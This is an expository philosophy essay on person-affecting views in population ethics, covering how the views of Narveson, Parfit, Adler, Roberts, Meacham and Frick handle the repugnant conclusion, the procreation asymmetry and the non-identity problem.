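# Person-affecting views and the repugnant conclusion

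## The repugnant conclusion and two person-affecting principles

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. Its best-known problem is what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any population whose members all have excellent lives, there is a better, much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living. Parfit found this unacceptable, and many philosophers agree. But theories that avoid it tend to imply something else that is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sorts the attempts to deal with it into eight kinds. One kind, person-affecting views, starts from the thought that morality is about what is better or worse for particular people, so a world does not improve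 merely because it contains more happy people.

Let a person's well-being be a number for how good their whole life is for them, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad. In outcome A, ten people each have +100, for a total of 1,000. In outcome Z, n people each have +1, for a total of n. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, so A and Z tie at n = 1,000, and Z is better if n is any larger. Even if the people in A each had a million, Z would be better with more than ten million people. Some trading of quality for quantity seems fine. The survey *Population Ethics* observes that almost everyone prefers our world of eight billion to a world with one slightly happier inhabitant. But on the total view, enough extra people can make up for any loss in quality, as long as their lives stay above zero.

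Parfit's conclusion that Z is *better* than A does not by itself settle what we should *do*. In a choice between the two, a strong version of the conclusion holds that we must choose Z, and a weak version holds that we may. The strong version follows from "Z is better" only with an extra premise, such as that we must always bring about the best outcome. Denying that Z is better does not rule out the weak version, because if neither outcome is better, it is natural to think that we may choose either.

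### Narveson's neutrality

The person-affecting idea entered the debate through a narrower question, whether utilitarianism gives us a duty to have happy children. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Jan Narveson (1967) granted that the duty seems to follow if the aim is the greatest total happiness, but denied that Bentham and Mill had that aim. He argued that a calculation of utility presupposes the people whose happiness is in question. If a couple decline to have a happy child, nobody goes without that happiness, but if they have a miserable child, somebody suffers, which is a reason against having the child. He concluded that concern for a child's welfare can create a duty not to have the child, but not a duty to have one.

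Philosophers now call this pair of claims the procreation asymmetry. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends it in this form: if we can foresee that someone's life would be worse than no life at all, we have a strong moral reason not to create that person, but the prospect of a good life gives us no moral reason to create anyone. The best-known version is Narveson's later slogan, from a 1973 paper: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005) quotes it as the most common intuition on the subject, admits to sharing it, and calls it the intuition of neutrality. Broome illustrates it with a couple who stay childless because their own lives will go better that way, although their child's life would have been good. Few of us think they act wrongly. More tellingly, we think the good life their child would have had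 gave them no reason to have the child, not even one outweighed by their own interests.

Narveson's argument assumes that conceiving someone cannot affect that person for the better. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* identified this assumption early. Without it, the principle "do what affects people for the better" may itself require us to create as many good lives as possible.

### The narrow principle

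The narrow principle holds that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, and it assumes that coming into existence does not count as becoming better off. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, an unfinished paper published after his death, Parfit (2017) states the same idea in terms of worse outcomes, saying that an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one.

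When no one lives in both A and Z, this principle implies that Z is better than A only if it is better for someone. The n people in Z have lives just worth living, but they would never have existed in A, and on this view they gain nothing by existing. The ten people in A do not exist in Z, so Z is not better for them either. Z is therefore not better than A, and the repugnant conclusion fails.

The same reasoning also implies that A is not better than Z. The ten people in A have wonderful lives, but they would not have been worse off had they never lived, and the people in Z do not gain by their own absence. The principle therefore rules out not only the repugnant conclusion but also what most people wanted to say, that A is clearly the better outcome. Parfit counts this as a strong objection to the principle. He also describes a counterpart for acts, on which no act can be wrong if it would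 be worse for no one. Choosing Z would be worse for no one, so this second principle permits it, which is the weak version of the repugnant conclusion.

If the ten people in A are also among the n people in Z, however, they drop from +100 to +1, so the principle at least allows A to be better. But it is odd that the ranking of A and Z should depend on whether Z includes these ten people.

The narrow principle also does not support both halves of the asymmetry. Parfit imagines Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. If never existing could not have been better for Sam, then Sam's existence is not worse for anyone, so under the narrow principle it cannot be a worse outcome. Narveson thought misery gives a reason against creating someone. The narrow principle alone cannot supply that reason, so its defenders have to add something that treats miserable lives differently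 from happy ones.

### A child born now or a different child later

Even people who accept a tie between A and Z tend to balk at what the narrow principle implies when the number of people stays the same. Parfit (1984) illustrates this in *The Non-Identity Problem*, from *Reasons and Persons*, with a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start that affects it throughout its life, though the life is still worth living. Had she waited several years, she would have had a different child and given it a better start. Parfit gives no figures, but suppose the child born now has +5 and the later child would have had +10.

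It seems plain that she should wait, but we can't explain this by saying that having a child now is worse for her child. The child with +5 could not have had the +10 life. Parfit claims only that if your parents had conceived a child more than a month earlier or later than they conceived you, that child would in fact have been somebody else. So the actual child's alternative to +5 was never existing, and if we set aside the girl herself and other people affected, her decision makes nobody worse off. This leads to the non-identity problem, in which the narrow principle implies that waiting would not have been better, and its counterpart for acts implies that she did nothing wrong.

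One can insist that waiting is better for "her child", meaning whichever child she has. Parfit replies that this relies on an ambiguity. In the same sense, a general could always make "his side" win by changing sides just before a defeat, but this wouldn't show military skill. The problem also arises for whole communities. If a community depletes its resources, the policy will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two everyone alive will owe their existence to it. Their lives may be far worse than the lives other people would have had under conservation, but the policy isn't worse for any of them.

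David Boonin, whom Parfit discusses at length, agrees that such choices can make things go much worse but denies that they are wrong, just as we may think it is not wrong to keep money that could have saved a distant child. Parfit replies that if waiting would burden no one and violate no one's rights, it is hard to see what could make it permissible to choose the much worse outcome. This seems right, at least against anyone who, like Boonin, already accepts that the outcome is worse.

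### Outcomes that beat each other in a circle

So far the narrow principle has only limited when one outcome can be better than another. Suppose we turn it into a method of ranking that compares any two outcomes only by how the people who exist in both fare. Now take three people, a, b and c, and three outcomes.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1 | 2 | does not exist |
| Outcome 2 | does not exist | 1 | 2 |
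| Outcome 3 | 2 | does not exist | 1 |

Outcomes 1 and 2 share only b, who has welfare 2 in outcome 1 and 1 in outcome 2, so outcome 1 is better. Outcomes 2 and 3 share only c, who does better in outcome 2, so outcome 2 is better. Outcomes 3 and 1 share only a, who does better in outcome 3, so outcome 3 is better. The ranking is cyclic, yet every outcome contains one person at 1 and one person at 2. In *The Person Affecting Restriction*, Arrhenius formulates the condition that two outcomes are equally good if we can pair off the people in them so that each has the same welfare as their partner. All three comparisons violate this condition.

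Parfit constructs the same pattern with lives of sixty and eighty years. He grants that "better" could be used this way, just as one sports team may always beat a second, which always beats a third, which always beats the first. But such a ranking is little help in choosing between outcomes. We could move from outcome 2 to outcome 1, then to 3, then back to 2, and every move would count as an improvement. Giving some weight to benefits for people who exist in only one outcome does not remove the cycle if those benefits count for even slightly less than others, because the gain to the person who exists in both outcomes still decides each comparison. Larry Temkin suggested that all three outcomes become equally good once all three are available, which makes the ranking of any two depend on what else we could choose. Parfit thought that which acts are right could depend on the available alternatives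 in this way, but not how good outcomes are.

Another of Parfit's examples is more damaging because a defender of the ranking cannot appeal to symmetry. In D, Mary lives to seventy and Kate to fifty. In E, Kate lives to sixty and Ruth to twenty-five. In F, Ruth lives to thirty and Jill to ten. Kate prefers E to D and Ruth prefers F to E, so ranking outcomes by the preferences of the people they share puts E above D and F above E. Yet each step makes things worse on any sensible view, and together they replace 120 years of life with 40.

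### Why neutral additions cannot all be equally good

We could instead stop ranking by shared people and take neutrality to mean that adding someone leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Broome showed that this cannot be true at every level of well-being. If we add Eve to the ten people in A at +1, neutrality implies that the result is as good as A. The same is true if we add her at +50. Since both enlarged worlds are as good as A, they must be as good as each other. But they contain the same eleven people, and the world where Eve has +50 is better, because she is much better off and the other ten are unaffected. So at most one level of well-being can be neutral in the sense of "equally good".

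The usual fallback is to say that adding Eve makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good, so the enlarged world is *incomparable* with A. This is consistent, but according to *Population Ethics*, such theories also make A and Z incomparable. Neither is then better than the other, which is the result the narrow principle gave.

It also has a less obvious problem. Suppose that adding Eve at +50 lowers each of the original ten from +100 to +99. Compare this with the world where the ten keep their +100 and Eve has +1. The ten lose 10 units in total and Eve gains 49, so let us grant that the world with Eve at +50 is better. If A were better than that world, A would also be better than the world with Eve at +1, which we said was incomparable with A. So the world with Eve at +50 is not worse than A. It is strange that adding Eve, whose existence was supposed to be neutral, prevents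 the ten people's loss from making the outcome worse.

### The wide principle

Parfit instead proposed keeping the person-affecting idea and giving up the claim that existing is no benefit. On the wide principle, coming into existence with a good life benefits a person, and one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whether or not the same people exist in both. Parfit's main argument is that if it can be bad for Sam to exist and suffer, although never existing would not have been better for Sam, then it can equally be good for someone to exist and be happy, although never existing would not have been worse for them. Even if harms matter more than benefits, it is hard to explain why existing could harm someone but not benefit them.

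The principle has two forms, which differ in how they add benefits together:

- On the total form, one outcome is better if the sum of benefits to people is greater.
- On the average form, one outcome is better if the benefit per person is greater.

Both principles solve the case of the 14-year-old girl. They imply that it is better to wait, because the later child would get 10 and the present child would get 5. They also rank the three outcomes in the table as equal, because each outcome gives one person 1 and another person 2.

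They disagree about A and Z. The total form compares 1,000 with n, so it leads to the repugnant conclusion at exactly the same point as the total view. Parfit rejected the wide principle for this reason in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the same difficulty starting from the total theory, which solves the non-identity problem because it makes no difference whether a choice is bad for anyone, but then leads to the repugnant conclusion.

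The average form compares an average of 100 with an average of 1, so it ranks A first however large n is. But it also ranks one person at +101 above ten billion at +100. It implies that a world containing a single person in agony at −100 improves if we add a million people at −99, since the average rises. Worse, suppose we start with A and must add either one person at −10 or a hundred people at +50. Adding the wretched life gives an average of 90 and adding the hundred good lives gives about 54.5, so the average form ranks adding the wretched life higher, which few philosophers have been willing to accept.

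In the 2017 paper, Parfit tried to combine the two forms. On the Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. Parfit compared one million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion people at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total, but each person in the smaller one gets a thousand times as much, and Parfit thought it plausible that this second fact matters more.

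This works for the numbers Parfit chose, but Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, pointed out that it fails for large enough ones. Parfit had allowed that much greater benefits in total outweigh slightly greater benefits to each person. Masny reads "much greater" as meaning that the ratio of the totals is, say, ten times the ratio of the benefits per person. With ten trillion people at level 1, the total is 10,000 times greater and the benefit per person is 1,000 times smaller, so the huge population counts as better. In our example, each person in A gets 100 times as much as each person in Z, so Z counts as better once its total is 1,000 times greater. This happens at n = 1,000,000, so the dual principle raises the threshold from a thousand people to a million.

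One could insist that the benefit to each person always takes precedence, but that would make one person at 80 better than a million people at 79. Or one could say that no total makes up for lives more than ten times worse. Masny shows that this produces another circle: a million people at 10 beat a thousand at 100, a billion at 1 beat the million at 10, and the thousand at 100 beat the billion at 1. Parfit may have anticipated some of this, since he ends the paper by conceding that the principle does not by itself avoid the repugnant conclusion, and he appeals to a separate belief that no sum of benefits in much worse lives could outweigh a great loss in quality.

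### A recent defence of narrow principles

Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, argues that philosophers gave up on narrow principles too quickly. Adler keeps the idea that the ranking of outcomes depends only on people's gains and losses, but allows comparisons between existing and never existing. Such comparisons seem to imply, absurdly, that a non-existent person can be worse off, but they avoid this if they hold only in the outcome where the person exists. For example, if Sam exists, this outcome may be worse for Sam than never existing, but if Sam doesn't exist, there is no fact about how Sam fares.

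This lets a narrow view handle miserable lives and the 14-year-old girl. It also leads to the repugnant conclusion, provided we can measure well-being on a single numerical scale. Adler's proof is short, and it works with our numbers if n is 2,000:

1. Start with the ten people in A and add 1,990 people at zero. For each of them this is exactly as good as never existing, so the new outcome is as good as A.
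2. Share the 1,000 units equally, so that all 2,000 people have +0.5. Adler takes a more equal distribution of the same total to be better.
3. Raise everyone to +1. This is better for all of them.
4. Replace them with 2,000 different people at +1. Who they are makes no difference, so this outcome, which is Z, is better than A.

Narveson would reject the first step, which treats a person's non-existence as a level of well-being from which they could gain. Adler thinks rejecting it is worse. If existence and non-existence are not comparable, one outcome can be better or worse than another only when somebody exists in both and fares differently. A world of wonderful lives would then be no better than a world of terrible ones if nobody lived in both, which Adler finds "too counterintuitive to be believed".

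## Roberts and Meacham on losses to people who exist

Like Adler and unlike Narveson, Melinda Roberts thinks we can compare existing with never existing. On her view, a happy person is better off existing, so a happy person we never create misses out on something. But she denies that this loss matters morally.

### Which losses count

Roberts calls this view variabilism, and set it out in a 2010 book on abortion and two 2011 papers. A person has a loss in an outcome whenever agents could have given them more well-being than they have there. In *Scholarship*, an annotated list of publications, Roberts explains that everyone matters morally, including people who could exist but never do. But a person's loss in an outcome counts fully if they exist at some time in that outcome, and not at all if they never do. The book applies this to abortion. If a person comes into existence only when thinking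 begins, then after an early abortion the person never exists, so the loss doesn't count. The loss in a late abortion does count, because the person already exists.

Gains count only when they avert a loss that counts. Both halves of the procreation asymmetry follow. Roberts assigns zero to never existing. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be at +50. If they don't, the child loses 50, but this loss doesn't count because the child never exists. Having the child would avert only this loss, so the child's gain doesn't count either, and the couple have no reason to have the child for its own sake. Now suppose the child's life would be at −50. If they have the child, it loses 50, and this loss counts because the child exists. Not having the child averts the loss, so that gain counts even though the child never exists to enjoy it, and the couple have a reason not to have the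 child.

One could try to get the same result by giving extra weight to people who actually exist. Chappell explored this view in a 2013 blog post, *Non-identity, Variability and Actualist Partiality*. On this view, a happy child's interests would count for more if we in fact have the child. Roberts replied in the comments that the strength of our reasons to have a child would then depend on whether we go on to have it. That seems mistaken, because we can't make a permissible act wrong just by doing it.

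Suppose again that no one lives in both A and Z. Whichever we choose, the only people with a loss are those who never exist, so neither outcome contains a loss that counts. Variabilism therefore avoids the strong version of the repugnant conclusion, that we must choose Z, but accepts the weak version, that we may. If the ten people in A also live in Z, each of them loses 99 there, and these losses count. Since A still contains no losses that count, we should choose A however large n is.

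### Frick's two objections

Frick objects, first, that variabilism doesn't explain why a loss to an existing person always matters when a gain to an existing person does not. Roberts's answer in 2011 was that the aim was only to find a consistent principle containing both halves of the asymmetry, and that counting gains in the same way would not produce one. Frick takes this to concede that variabilism has no support apart from its fit with the asymmetry.

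Roberts has since argued, in the comments on Chappell's post, that the distinction isn't arbitrary, because in one case a flesh-and-blood creature suffers the loss and in the other none does. In the conference paper *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, which renames variabilism the "loss distinction thesis", Roberts (2025) adds that gains and losses are two ways of describing the same facts, so a rule about losses makes a separate rule about gains unnecessary.

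I think this removes the appearance of two unrelated rules, but it doesn't show that we should start with losses. If we started with gains instead, and counted a gain only where the person who receives it exists, we would have a reason to create happy people but no reason to avoid creating miserable ones. Roberts rejects this rule because it implies that nobody could be better off never having existed. That is a good reason to reject it, but it gives someone who thinks both kinds of loss count no reason to stop counting one of them.

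Roberts offers an intuition in support. Suppose Ann's well-being is close to zero, and we can either raise it by some amount or create a new person, Ben, whose well-being would equal that amount. It seems clear that we should help Ann. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) agrees, but thinks the explanation may be that Ann is badly off. If we replace Ann with Annabelle, who is already doing very well, it is less clear that we should favor her over Ben. Chappell also describes a case in which a colony of flourishing people will appear in an unreachable realm unless you eat a particular apple. Chappell finds it obvious that you have a reason not to eat it, and suggests that we deny a duty to have children mainly because pregnancy and parenthood are so demanding. The apple case removes those burdens, but people who share Narveson's intuition may well remain neutral about the colony.

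Frick also objects that variabilism gives up the usual judgement about the 14-year-old girl. If she has a child now, the only loss falls on the happier child she could have had later, who then never exists, so nothing counts against her choice. In 2011 Roberts doubted that such choices are wrong at all, at least when they are best for everyone else. In a draft book, *Modal Ethics* (2017), Roberts instead argues that when the act is clearly wrong, the description of the case omits an option in which the same child is better off. Perhaps the girl could have this very child and find it a better home, in which case the child's loss counts. This may be true of many real cases, but Parfit can stipulate that there is no such option, and most people will still think the girl should wait.

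### Roberts on better outcomes and extinction

In *The Existence Puzzles* (2024), Roberts turns these ideas into a theory of which outcomes are better. Bykvist (2024), in a review also titled *The Existence Puzzles*, gives simplified versions of the two principles that handle the asymmetry. When only two outcomes are available, they come to this:

- One outcome is worse than the other only if it is worse for someone who exists in it. Roberts calls this the existence condition.
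- An outcome is worse if it contains everyone in the other outcome, is worse for at least one person who exists in it, and is better for nobody who exists in the other. This is the Pareto reduction principle.

The existence condition explains why it isn't worse to leave a happy child uncreated, and the Pareto reduction principle explains why it is worse to create a miserable one. When A and Z share no members, the existence condition implies that neither is worse than the other, so the new theory gives the same result as the old one here.

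Bykvist doubts that "loss" is the right word. Roberts compares a non-existent person's zero well-being with the zero sugar in a kitchen that has none. Everyone can agree that there is no well-being in that sense, but losing well-being normally means ending up at a lower level, and a person who doesn't exist has no level. Bykvist also imagines that humanity has a blissful future, but that one living person, Grumpy, would be very slightly better off if humanity painlessly died out, and no one else alive would be affected. The Pareto reduction principle implies that extinction is better, because survival is worse for Grumpy and better for nobody who exists if we go extinct. Given the close link Roberts draws between better outcomes and right acts, we would have to let humanity die out.

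Jeff McMahan holds that extinction would be the worst thing that could realistically happen. In the 2025 paper, Roberts replies that this doesn't follow unless the losses of people who never exist count. McMahan's challenge is a case in which we could settle a distant planet, creating a great many people with wellbeing of +10 and a smaller number at −10. If only the miserable people's losses count, it seems we must leave the planet empty.

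Roberts finds that hard to accept, and answers by looking at the choice from each possible settler's point of view. Suppose nine in ten will be happy. Each then has an expected well-being of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8, which is a good gamble. We may take gambles like this on behalf of a child who already exists, so Roberts thinks we may take this one too. Roberts still considers the settled planet the worse *outcome*, so on this view it can be permissible to bring about something worse. The reply depends on our not knowing which settlers would be miserable. If we knew, creating them would be a bad gamble for them, and the argument would no longer apply.

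### Meacham's rule

Variabilism identifies the losses that count, but it doesn't tell us how to choose when every option contains some. Meacham (2012), in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, proposes that we add them up. Meacham describes the rule as a quantitative version of an earlier view of Roberts's. It works like this:

1. For each person, find the highest well-being they have in any available option, counting options where they don't exist as 0.
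2. For each option, take everyone who exists in it and work out how far each of them falls short of their highest level. Meacham calls this shortfall harm.
3. Add up the harm in each option.
4. Choose an option with the smallest total.

Suppose two people would each have +10 in one option, and in another the first person would have +15 and the second 0. The harm is 5 in the first option and 10 in the second, so we should choose the first option. Whenever the same people exist in every option, the rule agrees with the total view. The sum of everyone's highest levels is then fixed, and the harm in an option is that sum minus the option's total well-being, so the option with the least harm always has the greatest total.

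By itself, the rule gives the same result for A and Z as variabilism. If no one lives in both, everybody is at their highest level, neither option harms anyone, and we may choose either. Meacham finds this unsatisfying, since most people think it would be wrong to choose Z. He responds by changing who counts as the same person.

Here Meacham draws on David Lewis's counterpart theory. According to Lewis, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some possible person who sufficiently resembles Bob is a plumber. The resemblance that matters varies with the conversation, but Meacham doesn't want the girl's obligations to vary with it too. So for moral purposes Meacham fixes how to match each person in one outcome with a counterpart in another:

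1. The matching is one-to-one, so nobody has two counterparts in the other outcome and no two people share one.
2. People who exist before the choice keep their identity. Their counterpart is someone with exactly the same history up to that point.
3. As many people as possible have counterparts. Meacham calls the matching "saturating" because of this condition.
4. If several matchings satisfy these three conditions, we use one that gives the outcome the least harm.

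The fourth condition matters when the populations differ in size. Suppose we can create either one person at +10, or two people at +10 and +5. If the lone person's counterpart is the person at +5, that person falls 5 short of their highest level. If the counterpart is the person at +10, nobody falls short. The fourth condition requires the second matching, so we may choose either option.

The third condition gives each of the ten people in A a counterpart in Z. Ten of the people in Z therefore have +1 when they could have had +100, and the harm in Z is 10 × 99 = 990. The other n − 10 people have no counterpart in A, so +1 is the most they could have. The harm in A is zero, so we must choose A. This rules out both the weak and strong versions of the repugnant conclusion for every n, because the harm in Z stays at 990 however large n is.

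The matching also gives the usual verdict that the 14-year-old girl should wait to have a child. She exists before the choice, so she is her own counterpart, and the third condition then matches the two possible children. Having a child now does 5 units of harm, because the child has +5 when it could have had +10, while waiting does no harm. The pairwise cycle among the three outcomes with a, b and c also disappears if none of these people exists yet. In each comparison, we match the two people at 1 with each other and the two people at 2 with each other, so neither option does any harm.

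The same reasoning would also require us to create one person at +101 rather than ten billion at +100, because one of the ten billion has a counterpart at +101 and so falls short by 1. This result is less welcome, and the average form of Parfit's wide principle shares it.

### Whether the pairing respects persons

Meacham leaves open whether these matchings show who is really the same person or are a separate relation that we use only in ethics. He concedes that on the second reading one could fairly call the view merely "person-affecting-ish", but replies that a view that solves Parfit's problems is interesting whatever we call it.

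But the dispute is about more than the name, because Meacham also claims that the matching justifies our first reaction to the girl's choice, that having a child now is worse for *her child*. Suppose she could never have a happier child later and must choose between a child at +5 and no child. Under Meacham's rule, having the child does no harm. If a different child at +10 becomes possible, having the child at +5 does 5 units of harm. Yet nothing has changed for the child at +5, which in both cases either has this life or never lives. Frick makes a similar point about attempts to explain the girl's mistake by what it does to her child, which would presumably also condemn having the child when no happier one was possible.

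The matching can also run in only one direction, unlike the relation of being the same person. When we choose between one person at +10 and two people at +10 and +5, the lone person may have the person at +5 as a counterpart, but the person at +5 may not have the lone person as theirs. The fourth condition also selects matchings because they keep harm low, regardless of what the people are like.

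Meacham argues more broadly that we should judge the rule and the matching as a package, partly by whether their verdicts are plausible. Even someone who rejects counterpart theory could follow the procedure, though Meacham admits it would then be less well motivated. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, isn't convinced by the exact conditions but likes the flexibility of the approach. Thomas borrows an example from Boonin in which we create either a horse with a good but modest life or a human with a much better one. It doesn't seem wrong to create the horse. Meacham's third condition pairs any two beings who matter morally, but a looser matching could pair two possible children without pairing a child with a horse.

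### Happy lives that offset nothing

Suppose we can create nobody, or create one person at +5 and another at −5. In Meacham's view, creating nobody does no harm, while creating the two people does 5 units of harm to the person at −5, so we must create nobody. Raising the happy person from +5 to a million wouldn't change this, because at +5 they were already as well off as either option could make them. Variabilism has the same structure, since it counts the loss at −5 but not the gain at +5.

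Some critics think that we may create a pair of people, one happy and one miserable, and that we must do so if the happy life is good by slightly more than the miserable life is bad. Meacham doesn't share this intuition. He imagines a deity who can add two people to a thriving world, one with a life as good as you like and one with a life only barely not worth living. He sees nothing wrong with the verdict that the deity should not add them.

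This is harder to accept when the whole human future is at stake. Suppose that painlessly ending humanity would harm eight billion living people by 20 units each, for a total of 160 billion. If humanity continues, 200 billion future people will have lives at −1, and many trillions will have lives at +100. Continuing does 200 billion units of harm, and the trillions of excellent lives do nothing to offset it, so the rule requires us to end humanity.

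Meacham has several replies to the charge that the view favours extinction. One is that our intuitions about extinction also reflect other concerns, such as a right to have children or the value of the species. Another is that any choice indirectly affects who lives and how well they live, so not having a child may lead to as much harm as having one. That seems right for a single couple, but if we end all future life, there will be no later people to be harmed.

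Meacham also suggests measuring harm by a person's expected well-being, so that a small risk of a bad life needn't count against having a child. Thomas objects that this rule would require us to create happy people in some cases, which the asymmetry was supposed to avoid. Suppose Eve will certainly exist with a well-being of +10 if we choose one act, and will almost certainly never exist if we choose another. If non-existence counts as zero, her expected well-being under the second act is close to zero, so that act seems to do her nearly 10 units of harm.

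Another of Thomas's arguments bears on Roberts's planet. In one example, we can create three people, two at +10 and one at −1. If we know who will get the bad life, the harm-minimising rule forbids creating them. If we don't, and the three are equally likely to get it, each has an expected well-being of about +6.3, so the gamble is good for each of them. But someone will certainly be at −1 in both cases, and Thomas sees at least some reason to treat them alike. Thomas tentatively concludes that we may, but don't have to, create a group whose lives are good on average. On this view, good lives can *offset* bad ones without giving us a reason to create anyone. A defender of Meacham therefore can't dismiss the extinction objection as a refusal to be neutral about creating happy people, because one can accept that neutrality and still reject the verdict.

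Person-affecting views differ on whether good lives can also make up for losses to people who exist anyway. Thomas describes a choice between Adam alone at +10, and Adam, Eve and Cain all at +9. Meacham's rule forbids the second option because Adam loses 1. Thomas calls this the hard verdict and notes that, on such a view, we couldn't let humanity continue if it meant even the slightest loss to the present generation. On a typical soft view, we may add good lives even if this makes existing people somewhat worse off, as long as the total doesn't fall. But if the ten people in A also live in Z, the soft view permits us to choose Z once n reaches 1,000, which is again the weak version of the repugnant conclusion.

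## Frick on reasons that depend on a person's existence

Roberts and Meacham both ask which losses count, but Frick thinks we should first ask how a person's well-being gives us reasons. In his view, most rivals of the total view share its assumption that if someone's well-being matters, we have a reason to bring about outcomes that contain it. They only restrict whose well-being matters, for instance to that of people alive now. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, replaces this assumption with the view that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence.

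If well-being is something to produce, we can produce it equally well by improving a life or by adding one. Frick points out that the same reasoning would be absurd for other values. We have reason to treat one another justly, but no reason to create more people so that they can treat one another justly. If we did, the demands of justice would never end, since we could always add more people who treat each other justly.

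His argument about well-being runs as follows:

1. It matters that people have well-being only because people matter.
2. A person matters because of properties they have, such as being able to choose ends.
3. Nobody has any properties in an outcome where they don't exist.
4. So if we don't create a happy child, the outcome contains nobody whose missing happiness should concern us, and we had no moral reason to create the child for its own sake.

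This reasoning also seems to imply that we have no reason to avoid creating a miserable child, because if we don't create the child, there is nobody whose freedom from misery could matter. Frick answers that the reason not to create the child comes from the other outcome, where the child exists and suffers. But a happy child would also exist in the outcome where we create them, and it isn't clear why we can't favour that outcome for their sake.

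Acting for someone's sake can mean making them better off than they would otherwise have been. In that sense we can't create a happy child for the child's sake, but if never existing is not better for anyone, we can't decline to create a miserable one for the child's sake either. It can also mean responding to how good or bad a life is for whoever lives it, and in that sense we can do both. Neither reading distinguishes the two cases in the way the procreation asymmetry requires. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, also denies that Frick's conclusion follows from the idea that we should act for people's sake.

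Frick also objects that the total view treats people as interchangeable containers for well-being. That may be a good reason to reject the total view, but it doesn't establish the asymmetry. We could care about each person separately and still think the good life someone would have is a reason to create them. Parfit's wide principle works roughly this way, and Frick grants that it avoids some of the total view's problems.

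### The analogy with promises

Suppose you are deciding whether to promise a neighbour that you will walk their dog tomorrow. If you promise, you have a reason to walk the dog. If you know you won't be able to, you have a reason not to promise. But being able to keep the promise is no reason to make it. Frick thinks that creating people has the same structure, and that this structure also appears outside morality. For example, you have a reason not to climb Everest if you lack an oxygen mask, but having a mask doesn't give you a reason to climb it.

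Aaron replies that someone who wants to produce as much good as possible can accept all of this about promises. If you are going to bring a friend some cookies, promising to bring them first usually produces no more or less good than just turning up with them. Breaking a promise is bad, but making and keeping one typically adds nothing. When a promise adds something, perhaps by cheering up a friend having a terrible morning, we have a reason to make it. A happy life, by contrast, is good for the person who lives it.

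Frick says that keeping a promise doesn't seem to add moral value that we should consider when deciding whether to make it. The analogy helps explain his view but is poor evidence for it, because likening a happy life to a kept promise assumes that the life's goodness gives us no reason to create it, which his opponents deny.

### The conditional reason and two rules of inference

Frick's basic claim is that we have a moral reason to ensure that, *if we create a new person, that person's life is at least worth living*. This reason has "wide scope" because it applies to the whole conditional. On a narrow-scope version, if we create a person, we then have a reason to make their life worth living. That reason would arise only once we create the person, so it couldn't be a reason against creating a child whose life is bound to be miserable.

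We could create a person whose life is worth living, create a person whose life is not worth living, or create nobody. Only the second makes the conditional "if we create a person, that person's life is worth living" false. Frick adapts two rules from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan to get from this conditional to a reason for or against having a particular child. The rules apply when we have a reason to ensure that if we do P, we do Q.

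- **Rule 1:** If we can no longer avoid doing P, we have a reason to do Q.
- **Rule 2:** If we cannot do Q, we have a reason not to do P.

If a child's life would be at −50 whatever anyone did, we can't make that life worth living, so Rule 2 gives us a reason not to create the child. If a child's life would be at +50, creating the child would satisfy the conditional, but so would creating nobody, and neither rule gives us a reason to create the child. Once the child exists, Rule 1 gives us a reason to make its life worth living.

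The rules require that something be *unalterable*, because otherwise they would let us derive reasons we don't have. Suppose we have a reason to ensure that, if we intend to rob a bank and need a drill, we get a drill. Forming the intention shouldn't be enough to give a robber a reason to get a drill. Under Rule 1 it isn't enough, because the robber can still abandon the plan.

But this restriction also leaves a gap, which Aaron mentions in a footnote. Suppose a couple could give a child a good life but will foreseeably neglect it so badly that its life is not worth living. Because they could prevent the child's misery, it is not unalterable, so Rule 2 gives them no reason not to have the child. They would still violate the original conditional by having and neglecting the child, but most of us think that their foreseeable neglect already counts against having it.

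Bykvist and Campbell (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*. They find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones, but argue that it explains the asymmetry only by appealing to a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect reaffirms the first. They also deny that the wide-scope principle helps.

Whether Rule 2 yields the asymmetry or its reverse depends on which conditional we start with. Suppose we started instead with a reason to ensure that, if we *don't* create a person, their life would *not* have been worth living. For the child at +50, the second part is false whatever we do, so Rule 2 gives us a reason to create the child. For the child at −50, the second part is true, so the conditional holds whatever we do and we have no reason to avoid creating the child. These results are the reverse of the asymmetry.

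Frick anticipates part of this worry. He concedes that it would beg the question to start from standards that we can have reason not to fail but never have reason to go and satisfy. He therefore first argues that we have no reason to create happy people, because well-being matters only because people matter. His defence of the asymmetry depends on that argument, which the two senses of "for someone's sake" make doubtful.

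### Three requirements for creating people

So far the theory only rules out lives that aren't worth living. A parent who could easily give a child +10 but gives it +5 would satisfy the conditional. Frick therefore has three requirements:

- **Threshold:** We have a reason to ensure that, if we create a person, their life is at least worth living.
- **Maximisation:** If we could create the same person at either of two positive levels, we have a reason to choose the higher level rather than the lower, if we create that person at all.
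- **Selection:** If we could create either of two different people with lives worth living, we have a reason to create the happier one rather than the other, if we create anyone.

The last two give what Frick calls *contrastive* reasons, which are reasons to do one thing rather than another and needn't be reasons to do either. The selection requirement implies that if the 14-year-old girl is going to have a child, she should wait and have the child at +10 rather than the child at +5. It gives her no reason to have the child at +10 rather than no child. By contrast, if we can give a small benefit to one existing person or a large benefit to another, we should give the large one, but we would have had a reason to give the small one if it had been the only option.

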